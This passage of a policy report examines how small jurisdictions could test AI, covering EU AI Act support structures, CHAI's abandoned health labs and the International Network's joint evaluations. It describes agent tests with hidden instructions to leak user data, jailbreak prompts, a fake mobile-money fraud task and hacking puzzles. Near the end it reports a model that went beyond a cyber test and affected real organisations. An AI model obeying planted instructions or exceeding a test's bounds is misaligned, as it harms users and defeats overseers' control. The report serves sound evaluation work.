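They postponed the act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include programs for marking school work. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as education and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices. Older systems used by public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The EU said it delayed the requirements mainly because the technical standards and many of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were not ready on time.

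The Maltese authority therefore could not yet hold the essay program to the high-risk requirements, even if a laboratory were ready to test it. This makes the missing facility less of a problem for now. The Commission has about a year to find a host, and the host has to recruit staff and develop its methods in the same year.

The amendments also moved supervision of some products from national authorities to the AI Office. The AI Office now has sole responsibility where the same company or group makes both a general-purpose model and the product built on it. It is also responsible for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. If Google sells Maltese schools an essay marker that runs on its own Gemini model, the AI Office supervises Google, whereas Malta supervises a Valletta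 company that builds one on the same model. In both cases Malta remains responsible for checking how the schools use it.

This relieves small states of some of the hardest cases, since the largest AI companies usually build products on their own models. Small states are still responsible for more obscure products. German and French authorities will probably never come across a program that only Maltese schools use, so there will be no test results from elsewhere to copy. An Article 84 structure would be most useful for products like this.

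A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises can ask the office to investigate. The request must describe the facts and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. A complaint from a few parents may not be enough, so a small authority still needs to run a basic test, or find someone else to run one, before handing over the case.

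The amendments also postpone the deadline for AI regulatory sandboxes, in which developers try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. Each member state must now have at least one running by 2 August 2027. As under the original act, several states may run one jointly, and the Commission may supply tools and technical support. Sandboxes mainly help developers before they sell a product, but staff who spent a year examining systems in a joint sandbox would learn much of what they need to check products already on sale.

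### The scientific panel and the EU evaluation capacity

Until an Article 84 structure exists, a national authority can turn to the act's scientific panel. CADE's *EU seeks experts for new scientific panel to oversee AI Act implementation* describes the Commission's June 2025 call for 60 independent experts, who serve renewable 24-month terms. The panel's purposes include supporting market surveillance authorities, according to Springlex (2025), an unofficial copy of the panel's rules. Authorities apply through the AI Office, and each request must be necessary and proportionate (Springlex, *Article 14 Requests for support by market surveillance authorities*). A state may have to pay for the help, but under the 2026 amendments it pays the same rate as the Commission.

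A panel member could help Malta choose the essays, decide how many it needs and interpret the marks. However, somebody would still have to write the essays, run them through the program and keep the records. Sixty people who serve in a personal capacity cannot do this routinely for 27 countries.

The Commission also plans an "EU evaluation capacity" for 2027, with a different purpose. According to its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), most of the leading organisations that test models for developers before release are outside the EU. The Commission wants a European alternative and will hold a call to set one up. Staff at the 2027 facility will measure what the most advanced models can do, above all in cyberattacks and perhaps in biology, and whether the developers' safeguards work. It will not be a conformity assessment body, so it will not certify that a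 model or product complies with the law.

Its main users will be the developers of those models, who have agreed under a code of practice to bring in outside evaluators. The developers then pass the evaluators' reports to the AI Office. A small state would benefit indirectly from the early warnings the Commission expects from this work, but it could not send in an essay program for testing. Because the companies being tested will also be the users, much depends on who counts as independent. The AI Office is working on a scoring system for independence, which it discussed in July with experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

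Meanwhile, the AI Office is bringing in outside testers. Woollacott (2026), in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, reported that two consulting firms, Capgemini and Wavestone, will work with France's national measurement and testing laboratory, LNE. The consortium will develop tools for evaluating cyber risks and carry out assessments on demand. It works for the AI Office, and its announced tasks do not include serving national authorities. But LNE's involvement suggests that public laboratories with some AI experience would be available if the Commission issued a call under Article 84.

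The EU's various facilities have similar names, but a national authority can use only some of them.

| Facility | Main users | Work | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI testing support structures (Article 84) | Market surveillance authorities, the Commission and other public bodies | Tests of products on sale, and technical advice | Duty in force since August; apparently none designated |
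| Scientific panel | The AI Office and national authorities | Expert advice | Rules in place; call for experts in June 2025 |
| EU evaluation capacity | Developers of the most advanced models | Evaluation of dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Announced for 2027 |
| Secure testing platform of the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre | Public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure | Trials of AI for defending computer systems; users bring their own model access and pay their own costs | Due in the last quarter of 2026 |
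| Testing and experimentation facilities | Companies developing AI | Trials before a product goes on sale | Running |

### The American plan for about 30 health laboratories

American hospitals faced a similar shortage of testing capacity. They were buying AI tools for diagnosis and office work, and the FDA did not have the staff to examine them all. At the end of 2023, the leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of health systems, technology companies and professional bodies, used an article in the medical journal JAMA to propose a partnership between government and industry. It would support a network of laboratories that shared their reports widely. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024) argued that the United States had no public, nationwide way to evaluate health AI objectively and keep assessing it in use.

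CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, spoke of roughly 30 laboratories that would reflect the country's geography and population, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. There was a good medical reason for having so many, because a program that predicts heart failure may work well on the patients of a large city hospital, whose records its makers used for training, and badly on older and poorer patients in a farming county. A laboratory needs records from the county's patients to detect the problem.

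CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* set out how the network would work. CHAI would begin with laboratories that already tested AI before hospitals used it, and certify that they met ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories. The laboratories would also have to follow FDA guidance on using good-quality patient data. They would measure a tool's accuracy, compare its performance across groups of patients, simulate its effect on a hospital's work, and study whether staff found it usable. After a hospital introduced the tool, they would check whether its performance declined. The results would be public.

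Rural clinics and poorly resourced community health systems often had nobody able to test a model on their own patients, and CHAI promised that the laboratories would do it for them. For a clinic with three doctors, this would have been much like the help that Article 84 offers the Maltese authority.

In October 2024 about 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas to discuss the laboratories. They were still asking who the main customers would be, who would pay to test a model, how laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest and how poorer organisations would get the results. Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year. By then senior officials in the Biden administration were promoting the idea in speeches, and one had announced in September that the government would launch a national network. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare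 at the time that he did not know what the announcement meant.

Deciding who should pay for testing was hard partly because the results would be public. A rural clinic could read a report for free, but every hospital would also have a reason to wait for another to pay for the test. If developers paid instead, the laboratories would mostly test products whose makers expected them to do well. Under either arrangement, the laboratories would be unlikely to test an unpopular tool used by one rural clinic.

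### Why CHAI gave up the laboratories

Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the idea collapsed around the start of 2025, after a series of conversations with health systems. One hospital, which he called among the best resourced in the country, was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of AI models and could not afford to do the same for many more. Anderson concluded that CHAI had misjudged the demand, and that doctors and nurses were less interested in testing a tool before purchase than in checking that it still worked once they were using it.

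This explanation is plausible, since a tool's accuracy can change after testing and a hospital needs to notice when it does. But rural clinics have different needs from rich hospitals. A rich hospital has its own data scientists to test products before it buys them, and it uses so many products that supervising them becomes the main expense. A clinic considering its first AI tool has none to supervise yet and lacks the staff to test one before buying it. The explanation also doesn't fully account for dropping the laboratories, because CHAI's plan had included monitoring after deployment from the beginning, and the laboratories could have started with that.

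Some of CHAI's critics blame the way it was run. An executive with direct knowledge of its work told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI rushed to promise specific products before its members had agreed on the most important work. The executive spoke anonymously, so the account is harder to check, but the unanswered questions in Las Vegas support it. CHAI did not announce the change of direction until June 2025. Even then, Anderson called it a matter of "naming conventions", and on 3 June he told members that the laboratories were "not dead".

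Others objected to the network itself. The investment firm a16z argued that established companies such as Google and Microsoft had too much influence over CHAI and could use it to keep start-ups out of the market. In June 2024, Republican members of Congress warned the FDA against handing its responsibilities to a body that did not guarantee small businesses a place in its governance. Two senior health officials, one of them from the FDA, resigned their non-voting seats on CHAI's board the following month. Intellectual property was another concern, because a laboratory inside a university hospital might test a product that competed with the hospital's own.

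The strongest attack on CHAI came from the Trump administration in October 2025. Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, the head of the FDA, wrote in the *Washington Examiner* that CHAI was trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body. They objected that Biden administration officials had sat on its board while the health department was planning outside audits of AI developers. They wrote that the government would not make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories it could not hold accountable. Microsoft and Amazon then left CHAI.

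By Anderson's account, the plan had ended months before the article appeared, so the article could not have been the cause. The earlier change of government may have contributed. Just before leaving office, the Biden administration said it might write rules to support public-private testing of health AI. Such rules could have given the laboratories a steady supply of work, but they became less likely under the new administration. Anderson does not give this as a reason, and says his meetings with the new officials were going well at the time.

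O'Neill and Makary also had a point that applies outside the United States. If hospitals can hardly buy a product without a particular laboratory's approval, that laboratory has some of a regulator's power, whatever its legal status. To deal with this, the EU has the Commission designate and review the laboratories, and it leaves legal decisions to public authorities. CHAI had set requirements for its laboratories, but no law established who could overrule one of them.

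### What replaced them

In late May 2025, shortly before it announced the change, CHAI started one project that resembled the original plan. It partnered with the company BeeKeeper AI and two medical schools, Icahn in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. The schools supplied patient records with identifying details removed. BeeKeeper can run different developers' heart-failure programs on these records inside a secure computing environment. Buyers could then compare several products on the same patients, which they cannot do when each developer reports results from its own data.

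Most of CHAI's new partners do something else. Companies such as Signal1 sell hospitals software for tracking the AI tools they already use. CHAI at first called them "assurance resource providers", but in February 2026 it told them to stop describing themselves as certified by CHAI. The programme is now a broader partner programme. This tracking software may well be useful to a hospital with 100 AI tools, but it gives a rural clinic no independent opinion on which tool to buy, and the clinic would have to pay for the software too.

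While CHAI was planning the laboratories, Anderson said at least 32 companies were interested in taking part. He later said many of them had become the new partners. Fierce Healthcare could not confirm whether all 32 had heard about the change. Three of the partners said they had joined CHAI or begun formal relations with it only in 2025.

Other organisations have taken over parts of the work. In the second half of 2025, several, including the health accreditor URAC and the Consumer Technology Association, announced certification programmes for hospitals or developers that follow certain technical and ethical standards. A certificate may show that its holder has sensible procedures, but not how accurate a particular tool is on a given clinic's patients.

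The American Heart Association and a company called Dandelion Health are working on something closer to the original idea. Their laboratory is meant to test programs that predict heart disease and related conditions, so it will not help a clinic that wants to test a chatbot. It is much smaller than CHAI's planned network, but the narrow scope should help, because the testers can use one kind of data and agree on what a correct prediction is.

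After a series of pilots, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026) recommended an AI Assurance Lab that would give medical researchers shared benchmarks, testing methods and guidance. The pilots showed that researchers were building their own tools at great expense, often duplicating one another's work. As of March 2026 the laboratory was still a recommendation, and it was intended for researchers, not for clinics choosing a product.

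CHAI's experience suggests that a pool for small jurisdictions should decide who can order a test, and who pays, before it recruits laboratories. It should also ask its poorest members what they need, since they have the least capacity to test AI themselves and are unlikely to dominate discussion at a conference. The EU has put at least the first of these steps in writing.

### Estonia and Southeast Asia

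A few smaller countries are trying to build their own testing facilities. Estonia, with about 1.4 million inhabitants, announced an AI testbed in February 2026. According to *Estonia Launches AI Testbed to Support Safe, Trustworthy Development* (Werner, 2026), public bodies, companies and researchers can apply by sending the justice ministry a short description of their system. Officials then assess its risks and which rules apply. Accepted projects get an agreed testing plan and access to testing tools, secure data and powerful computers. At the end, the applicant may receive a written report on whether the system complies with the rules.

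The service is free for government agencies and small and medium-sized companies. An Estonian town that wants to use AI to sort applications for social housing could therefore have the system examined before any resident depends on it, without paying a consultant. The supplier would probably have to cooperate, because the town could not provide access to the system's inner workings by itself.

The government expected tests under real-world conditions to begin in the second half of 2026, with strict supervision and time limits. Werner's account dates from the launch, so it describes what Estonia intended to offer and contains no results. The testbed is also a national service, so Latvia or Malta would need an agreement with Estonia to use it. The AI Act's provision for joint sandboxes could be the basis for one. Estonia might then do for certain AI systems what Lithuania does for electronic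 equipment.

The Southeast Asian countries in ASEAN agreed in 2025 to set up an AI safety network. They range from Indonesia, with more than 280 million people, to Brunei, with fewer than half a million. The agreement provides a way for governments to cooperate but did not itself create a testing laboratory. How much Brunei benefits will depend largely on whether a larger member such as Singapore, which already has an AI safety institute, commits to testing systems that its neighbours send.

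## Joint testing by national AI institutes and the search for common methods

Singapore's AI safety institute already tests models together with institutes on other continents. These institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), whose ten members have published reports on three joint testing exercises. In each, several members evaluated the same models and compared their methods. The reports do little to help a government choose a product, but they detail what goes wrong when public bodies in different countries try to run the same test.

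### The Network and its members

The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. The UK became coordinator at the same time and promised to lead the writing of common guidance during 2026.

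The members also have national interests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, represents the United States in the Network. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the center takes part partly to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and intends to keep advocating US interests. Other governments presumably do the same less openly. Malta is represented only through the EU, and Iceland is not represented at all.

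### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise in October and November 2024. They tested one model with downloadable weights, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, using public benchmarks on which strong models already scored well. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) explained that the aim was to practise testing together, so it didn't matter that the scores would be largely predictable.

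One of the benchmarks, GSM8K, consists of maths word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples. Yet Singapore's first result was 89.9% correct, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the United States.

The three teams then exchanged code and read one another's records of the model's answers. They traced the gap to the limit on answer length and to how their programs extracted the final number. If the limit cuts off an answer before the last line, or the program picks the wrong number, a correct solution counts as a mistake. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, so more than half of the apparent mistakes in its first result came from the test.

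The differences on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, came instead from how each team prompted the model. The British team gave it basic instructions and got a score of 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The American team had the model reason step by step, spent time improving the instructions and got 82.7. All three results are valid, but the American score is closer to what the model can do for an expert, and the British one is probably closer to what a busy teacher would get.

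Only the United States ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers general knowledge in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. However, the worked examples were always in English, which may have lowered the scores in other languages. The members concluded that native speakers should help prepare such tests.

### Safeguards in ten languages

Native speakers had a much larger part in the next exercise, held in February 2025 according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Britain led a separate strand on cybersecurity, but most of the published detail concerns languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested whether the safeguards of two models, Mistral Large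 and Gemma 2, worked in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu.

The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The members translated more than 6,000 prompts, often by correcting a machine translation. Singapore ran them on both models using its own testing software, Moonshot. Another AI model, the "judge", then marked each answer as acceptable or not. People at the national institutes also marked the answers in their own languages, and their marks overrode the judge's wherever the two differed. Japan and Australia also reran the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own set-ups.

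On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues don't say which model was which. Other languages did slightly worse than English overall, mostly within 10 to 15 points, though English did worse than several of them on privacy. Jailbreaking was the weakest area.

The judge disagreed with the human markers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest for Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). Most often, the judge accepted an answer because it opened with a warning, even though harmful advice followed. In one case, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what kind of hair sample would work. The judge accepted this answer, but the human marker did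 not.

The national teams also noticed problems that a central institute would probably have missed. One prompt treated copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a breach of copyright, but the Canadian team pointed out that copyright in Eliot's work had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt tested nothing there, however good the translation. When asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's father, a model produced incomprehensible Telugu, then switched to English and wrote that the actress Reese Witherspoon lives in Reykjavík.

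### AI agents in nine languages

In July 2025 the Network published its largest exercise so far, on AI agents. These systems plan a series of steps and carry them out with tools such as email or file search. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report on the exercise's two strands. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity.

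Singapore's strand used 156 tasks in English and in eight translations: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others the request was harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. The agent had to ignore the instruction and still complete the request. Other harmless requests were easy to mishandle, such as posting tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so no agent could do real damage.

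The larger of the two agents, Model A, passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller, Model B, about 23%. Model A did better in every language, with pass rates ranging from about 33% to 57%, compared with 14% to 35% for Model B. With 156 tasks and a single run, a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks. The models' names are secret, so a ministry cannot tell whether it is about to buy one of them.

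A pass does not always show that an agent is safe. The Canadian team found that both agents often failed to operate the tools in Farsi. An agent that can't follow a hidden Farsi instruction passes the test, but a better version of it might obey. The Canadians therefore expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. The French team objected to adding up results from such different tasks, since a pass means refusing in some and completing the work in others.

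Kenya's institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks. In one, the agent had to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and send a customer a false link for changing their mobile-money PIN. Both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu, a language of southern India. The Kenyan task exposed a weakness in another region's language, which is a good argument for pooling test material even when members' languages and problems differ.

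### Why automated scoring failed in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili

Two judge models marked the agents' work, and national teams marked it again by hand. The better model's marks differed from the human marks on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other model's on 23% to 41%. Seah and colleagues found that disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most types of task.

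One judge officially supported only English. In a task about giving a customer a false payment code, human markers failed both agents in English and in Telugu. This judge also failed the agent in English but passed it in Telugu.

The agents' behaviour was also harder to classify. In Telugu, Model A partially carried out 36% of the fraud tasks, compared with 14% in English. People counted a half-finished fraud as a failure, whereas the judges sometimes passed it because the harmful act was incomplete. In Kiswahili, Model B often asked for more information when it should have refused. On the Kiswahili fraud tasks, the English-only judge disagreed with people about 53% of Model B's responses but only 22% of Model A's. The judge and the language were the same for both models, so a poor grasp of Kiswahili cannot explain this gap.

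Translation also caused problems because many of the simulated tools required an exact match. If a tool listed a name in Telugu script and the agent searched for it in Latin letters, the search found nothing. In Hindi, one agent failed because it translated the names into English, while another left them untranslated and succeeded. When an agent stopped for a technical reason like this, the marker had to decide whether it would otherwise have acted safely.

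A language's rank in one exercise does not reliably predict its rank in the next. Kiswahili was not among the six languages with more than 5% disagreement in the earlier exercise, and Japanese, which ranked worst there, was not among the worst three for agents. The ranking for agents is also uncertain. Australia's chapter on Mandarin gives a disagreement rate of 65% for one judge on leaks of information, far above the 41% maximum in the main text. The Australians attribute part of the gap to responses that people had marked as impossible to assess, which the main figures leave out.

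Human markers don't always agree either. On what appear to be the same 25 harmless tasks in English, Model B's pass rate is 12% in the Australian chapter and 28% in the Japanese one. But the difference between human markers and the judge was much larger. The judge in the Japanese comparison passed Model B on 72% of those tasks. On English tasks with hidden instructions to leak data, it was too strict, passing Model A on 28% while people passed it on 84%. A ministry using such a judge would need people to mark a sample in each language and for each type of task, because subtracting a fixed amount from the judge's scores would not correct errors in both directions.

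### How settings changed the cybersecurity results

In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two other models, E and F, on hacking puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent must find hidden text by breaking a code or a program. The set included 79 puzzles from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench. The testers made ten attempts at each puzzle, then repeated the tests with different settings.

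They first looked at temperature, which controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. As they raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions on Intercode, but its score fell by 39%. Model F's score hardly changed, possibly because other settings already limited it to likely words. South Korea varied Model A's temperature on the fraud and leakage tasks and saw no significant effect. A pool therefore cannot assume that a temperature that suits one model will suit another. The conclusions of the cybersecurity strand wrongly describe F as the sensitive model, although the detailed results show that it was E, so anyone who read only the conclusions would adjust the wrong model.

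The number of attempts at each task also affected the results. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did so on 39. With only one attempt at each puzzle, many of the results would depend on luck. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and changed little after that. The testers also had to decide what counts as success. One success in ten attempts may be alarming if the worry is that an agent could break into a hospital's computers, but a school that wants a reliable assistant should care about the average success rate.

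Other settings mattered less than one might expect. When the testers doubled the limit on Model E's text, it solved almost no more Cybench puzzles, even though it had reached the original limit on about 81% of its failed attempts. Changes to the instructions had no significant effect in the statistical analysis, unlike in the pilot's reading test.

Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which alone ruined four of ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of technical problems in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The search was crude, and the agents could have solved some of these puzzles another way, but their scores may still be too low. In a test for dangerous capabilities, scores that are too low would make a model look safer than it is.

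### The common guidance of July 2026

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science addressed many of these problems in their first common guidance, *Best Practice*, which they released at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic scoring.

| Stage | What evaluators should do | Related problem in the exercises |
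|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Decide on the purpose and define exactly what the test measures; use the same scoring rules for every model; keep the final questions separate | Three institutes measured different things with the same reading test |
| During the test | Keep full records of the model's and the judge's answers, with the model version, the company running it, the code version, the instructions and all settings, including those tried and rejected | The teams found the fault in the maths scores only by reading one another's records |
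| In the report | Give the uncertainty, the number of attempts and how they were combined, the amount of reasoning allowed, whether safeguards were on, and any sign that the model recognised the test | Agents solved about half of one set of puzzles only some of the time |

Evaluators who want to know the most that each model can do may adapt the instructions to it, provided they record every change. They should not make these changes while looking at the questions that will produce the final score, because the instructions may then suit those questions and little else.

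The guidance therefore suggests dividing the questions into three separate groups: two to five for exploration, 70 to 80% for improving the instructions, and 20 to 30% for the final measurement. A small jurisdiction may not have enough material for this. If Iceland's ministry had 200 translated passages, it would have only 40 to 60 for the final measurement. At an error rate of 3%, it would expect to find one or two errors in them, too few for a useful estimate. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and a ministry testing a finished product with fixed instructions could use nearly all its passages for the final measurement.

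Evaluators should also compare an automated judge with human markers on a representative sample. They should start with a small trial and check that the results roughly match the developer's published ones. A large difference may mean that the company running the model has set it up badly or is using a compressed version. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the need for several attempts.

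The guidance doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret a result. It also excludes tests of safeguards and agents, although much of its advice applies to agents too. Two of the Network's three exercises therefore fall outside its scope. Much of the work on Icelandic textbooks does too, because somebody would have to build a new test for it.

The members had already admitted in February 2026 that they disagreed on several points. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement, including that evaluations should account for different languages and cultures, and five open questions. The members had not settled whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm, or how flexible report templates should be. They were also unsure which tests to run when money and staff are short,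 how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, and how to test a complete AI system rather than the model inside it.

Three institutes had offered answers to some of these questions by July, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute recommends testing complete systems in realistic conditions and scoring them with a mix of fixed rules, AI judges and people. Canada's favours publishing as much as possible, except for details that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. France's advises evaluators to begin with the decision they want to inform and ask which results would change it. They can then start with a light test and test further only if it finds something.

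The French advice is the most useful for a small government, but it is one institute's view. The common guidance does not yet settle whether cheaper versions of an evaluation are good practice, or which steps a poorly funded evaluator should put first. The members plan to work on agents next.

### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Adan and colleagues examined four dimensions of each participant's control over its own testing. "Power" covers who decides what to test and who controls the means of testing it. "Access" covers the terms on which evaluators get those means and how long they can keep them. "Adequacy" is whether the work is rigorous and fits local conditions. "Independence" is whether evaluators can choose a test, run it, publish the results and continue without anyone's approval.

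Their most useful distinction is between two kinds of power, design authority and infrastructure authority. An institute has design authority if it decides which harms to test for and which tasks, measures and scoring rules to use. It has partial design authority if it contributes tasks or translations to a framework that someone else has set. It has infrastructure authority if it controls the computers, data, money and access to models that a test requires.

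Adan and colleagues first applied these ideas to their twelve African projects, which date from 2022 to 2025. In four, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and all or most of the design. Two of these were the Network's language and agent exercises, in which Kenya took part. In the others, an American team evaluated medical models on African herbal remedies, and a Spanish team tested software on ultrasound scans from African hospitals.

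African researchers led the design of five projects but did not control the means of testing. One of these, Uhura, translated two tests into six African languages, but the team had to run them through the online services of OpenAI and Anthropic, partly on free credits from OpenAI. Two others studied existing tests or research and ran no models.

In the remaining three projects, African teams led the design and held at least some of the infrastructure. Sunbird AI in Uganda had a grant for its computing. South African universities used their own machines and paid cloud services to test models on tweets in five languages. Adan and colleagues judged only these two projects to be highly independent. They rated Lelapa AI in South Africa as partially independent because it relied on credits that Microsoft could withdraw.

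No project reached more than partial independence through control of the design alone. This result follows partly from the definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, an overlap they acknowledge. Twelve projects are also too few for statistical analysis.

To check whether the pattern was specific to Africa, they reviewed the published roles of all ten Network members. Ten members in three exercises would give 30 records, but the United States did not take part in the last exercise, which leaves 29. The table covers only the two later exercises because, for the pilot, only the three leaders' roles are on record.

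| Member | Language and cybersecurity exercise, early 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom | Each led a strand and ran models | Each led a strand and ran models |
| Japan | Shared the lead and ran models | Translation, marking and analysis |
| Australia | Designed new parts and ran models | Designed new parts and ran models |
| France | Designed new parts | Designed new parts and ran models |
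| South Korea | Translation, marking and analysis | Designed new parts and ran models |
| EU AI Office | Discussion and analysis | Ran models and helped with analysis |
| Kenya | Marking and analysis | Designed new parts |
| Canada | Translation, marking and analysis | Translation, marking and analysis |
| United States | Help with the cybersecurity analysis | Did not take part |

The institutes that led an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya's role in the design grew between the two later exercises. In the earlier one, its staff marked answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the later one, which tested agents, they also wrote the fraud tasks and tools and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Four institutes that did not lead the agent exercise designed new parts of it, and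 Kenya's was the only one with no record of running a model.

Canadian staff translated, marked and analysed material in Farsi and other languages, much as Kenyan staff did in Kiswahili. Canada is much richer than Kenya but has no documented model runs either, so lack of money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. By contrast, the EU AI Office ran cybersecurity tests in the agent exercise, but there is no record of it designing any.

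The study's main weakness is that published documents cannot show whether an institute chose its role. Canada may have offered to do the language work because it had the right people and saw no need to duplicate Singapore's runs. Kenya may have done the same, or it may have wanted to run models but lacked the means. Adan and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to interview the participants. They also note that a report may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so an institute with no documented runs may still have done some.

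The documents also differ on who led the agent exercise. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Japan as one of the leaders, whereas Seah and colleagues name only Singapore and the UK as leaders of its two strands.

A missing run may not mean that a country is unable to test. Japan ran its own tests in the language exercise but has no documented runs in the agent exercise a few months later. It is very unlikely to have lost the ability in between, so it probably left the work to others.

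### Whether a small member needs to run the models

A small jurisdiction may be sensible to let others run the tests, just as Grenada relies on the measles laboratory in Trinidad. A small AI institute could write tasks and mark answers in its own language, which no large institute can easily do for it, and let Singapore or the UK operate the software. A government can believe a result without independence as Adan and colleagues define it, provided it knows that somebody competent ran the right test and that somebody else would have noticed a mistake.

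If Singapore had worked alone in the pilot, its first maths score might well have gone uncorrected. Two other institutes ran the same benchmark and all three shared their records, which revealed the fault. A pool needs this kind of comparison for its important results, but its smallest members don't have to run the tests themselves.

Small members can also use experts from outside government. Australia drew on a national research agency, a university institute and several private or non-profit groups for both of the later exercises. A country with one or two officials in charge of AI testing could ask a university to mark answers or repeat part of a test.

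A member that relies on tests run by others still needs some rights. Adan and colleagues propose that every participant lead at least one area of testing and receive direct access to models and computing power. This might burden a government with one or two specialists more than it helps. Their other proposals would suit such a government better: written terms of access, a check of automated judges in each language, and the right to publish separately and keep using the test materials. Kenya could then disagree publicly with Singapore's scoring or take its fraud tasks to another institute.

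Anyone with enough computing power can already rerun the tests from the language exercise, because the test sets are public and both models have downloadable weights. The agent exercise is harder to repeat because Seah and colleagues do not name the models and some of the weights are not public.

Specialisation works less well when members disagree about what to test. Kenya's ten tasks made up about 6% of the fraud and leakage set, and the rest came from existing collections that mostly reflect other countries' concerns. If the institutes with the computers always set the agenda, a small member may get excellent tests that it would not have chosen. Countries outside the Network have even less influence. Iceland, for example, is not a member and so cannot propose a test of school textbook translation at the Network, and none of the three exercises tested anything similar.

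## Getting access to the system that is to be tested

Once a pool of jurisdictions has agreed on a test, it still needs access to the system, which usually requires the supplier's permission. The terms of that permission determine what the tester can find out, and sometimes who may read the findings.

### Four forms of access

A tester that downloads a model's weights can run the model on its own machines and repeat a test whenever it likes. It can also switch off safeguards, examine the model's internal workings and keep the copy for years, which is very useful for studying dangerous capabilities. But a product such as a tutoring program also has hidden instructions, filters and perhaps a library of schoolbooks, and a tester that has only the weights must rebuild these parts or leave them untested.

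A public interface is an ordinary account, or a paid connection through which a program sends questions to the system. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, independent auditors typically get nothing more, and developers rarely let them see training data or code. A public interface is the best form of access for the Icelandic textbook test, because the tester uses the system as a teacher would. It also suits a comparison of matched essays, but it can't show what the supplier does with pupils' data. Adan and colleagues cite research in which people who probed models risked losing their accounts or facing legal threats. A public body should therefore get the supplier's written consent before it starts testing.

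A developer can use a privileged interface to give chosen testers something that customers don't have, such as an unreleased model or one without its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute had this access in 2026 when it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. The institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, which was then its normal practice but no longer is. A small institute offered such access should first ask whether it can contain the model.

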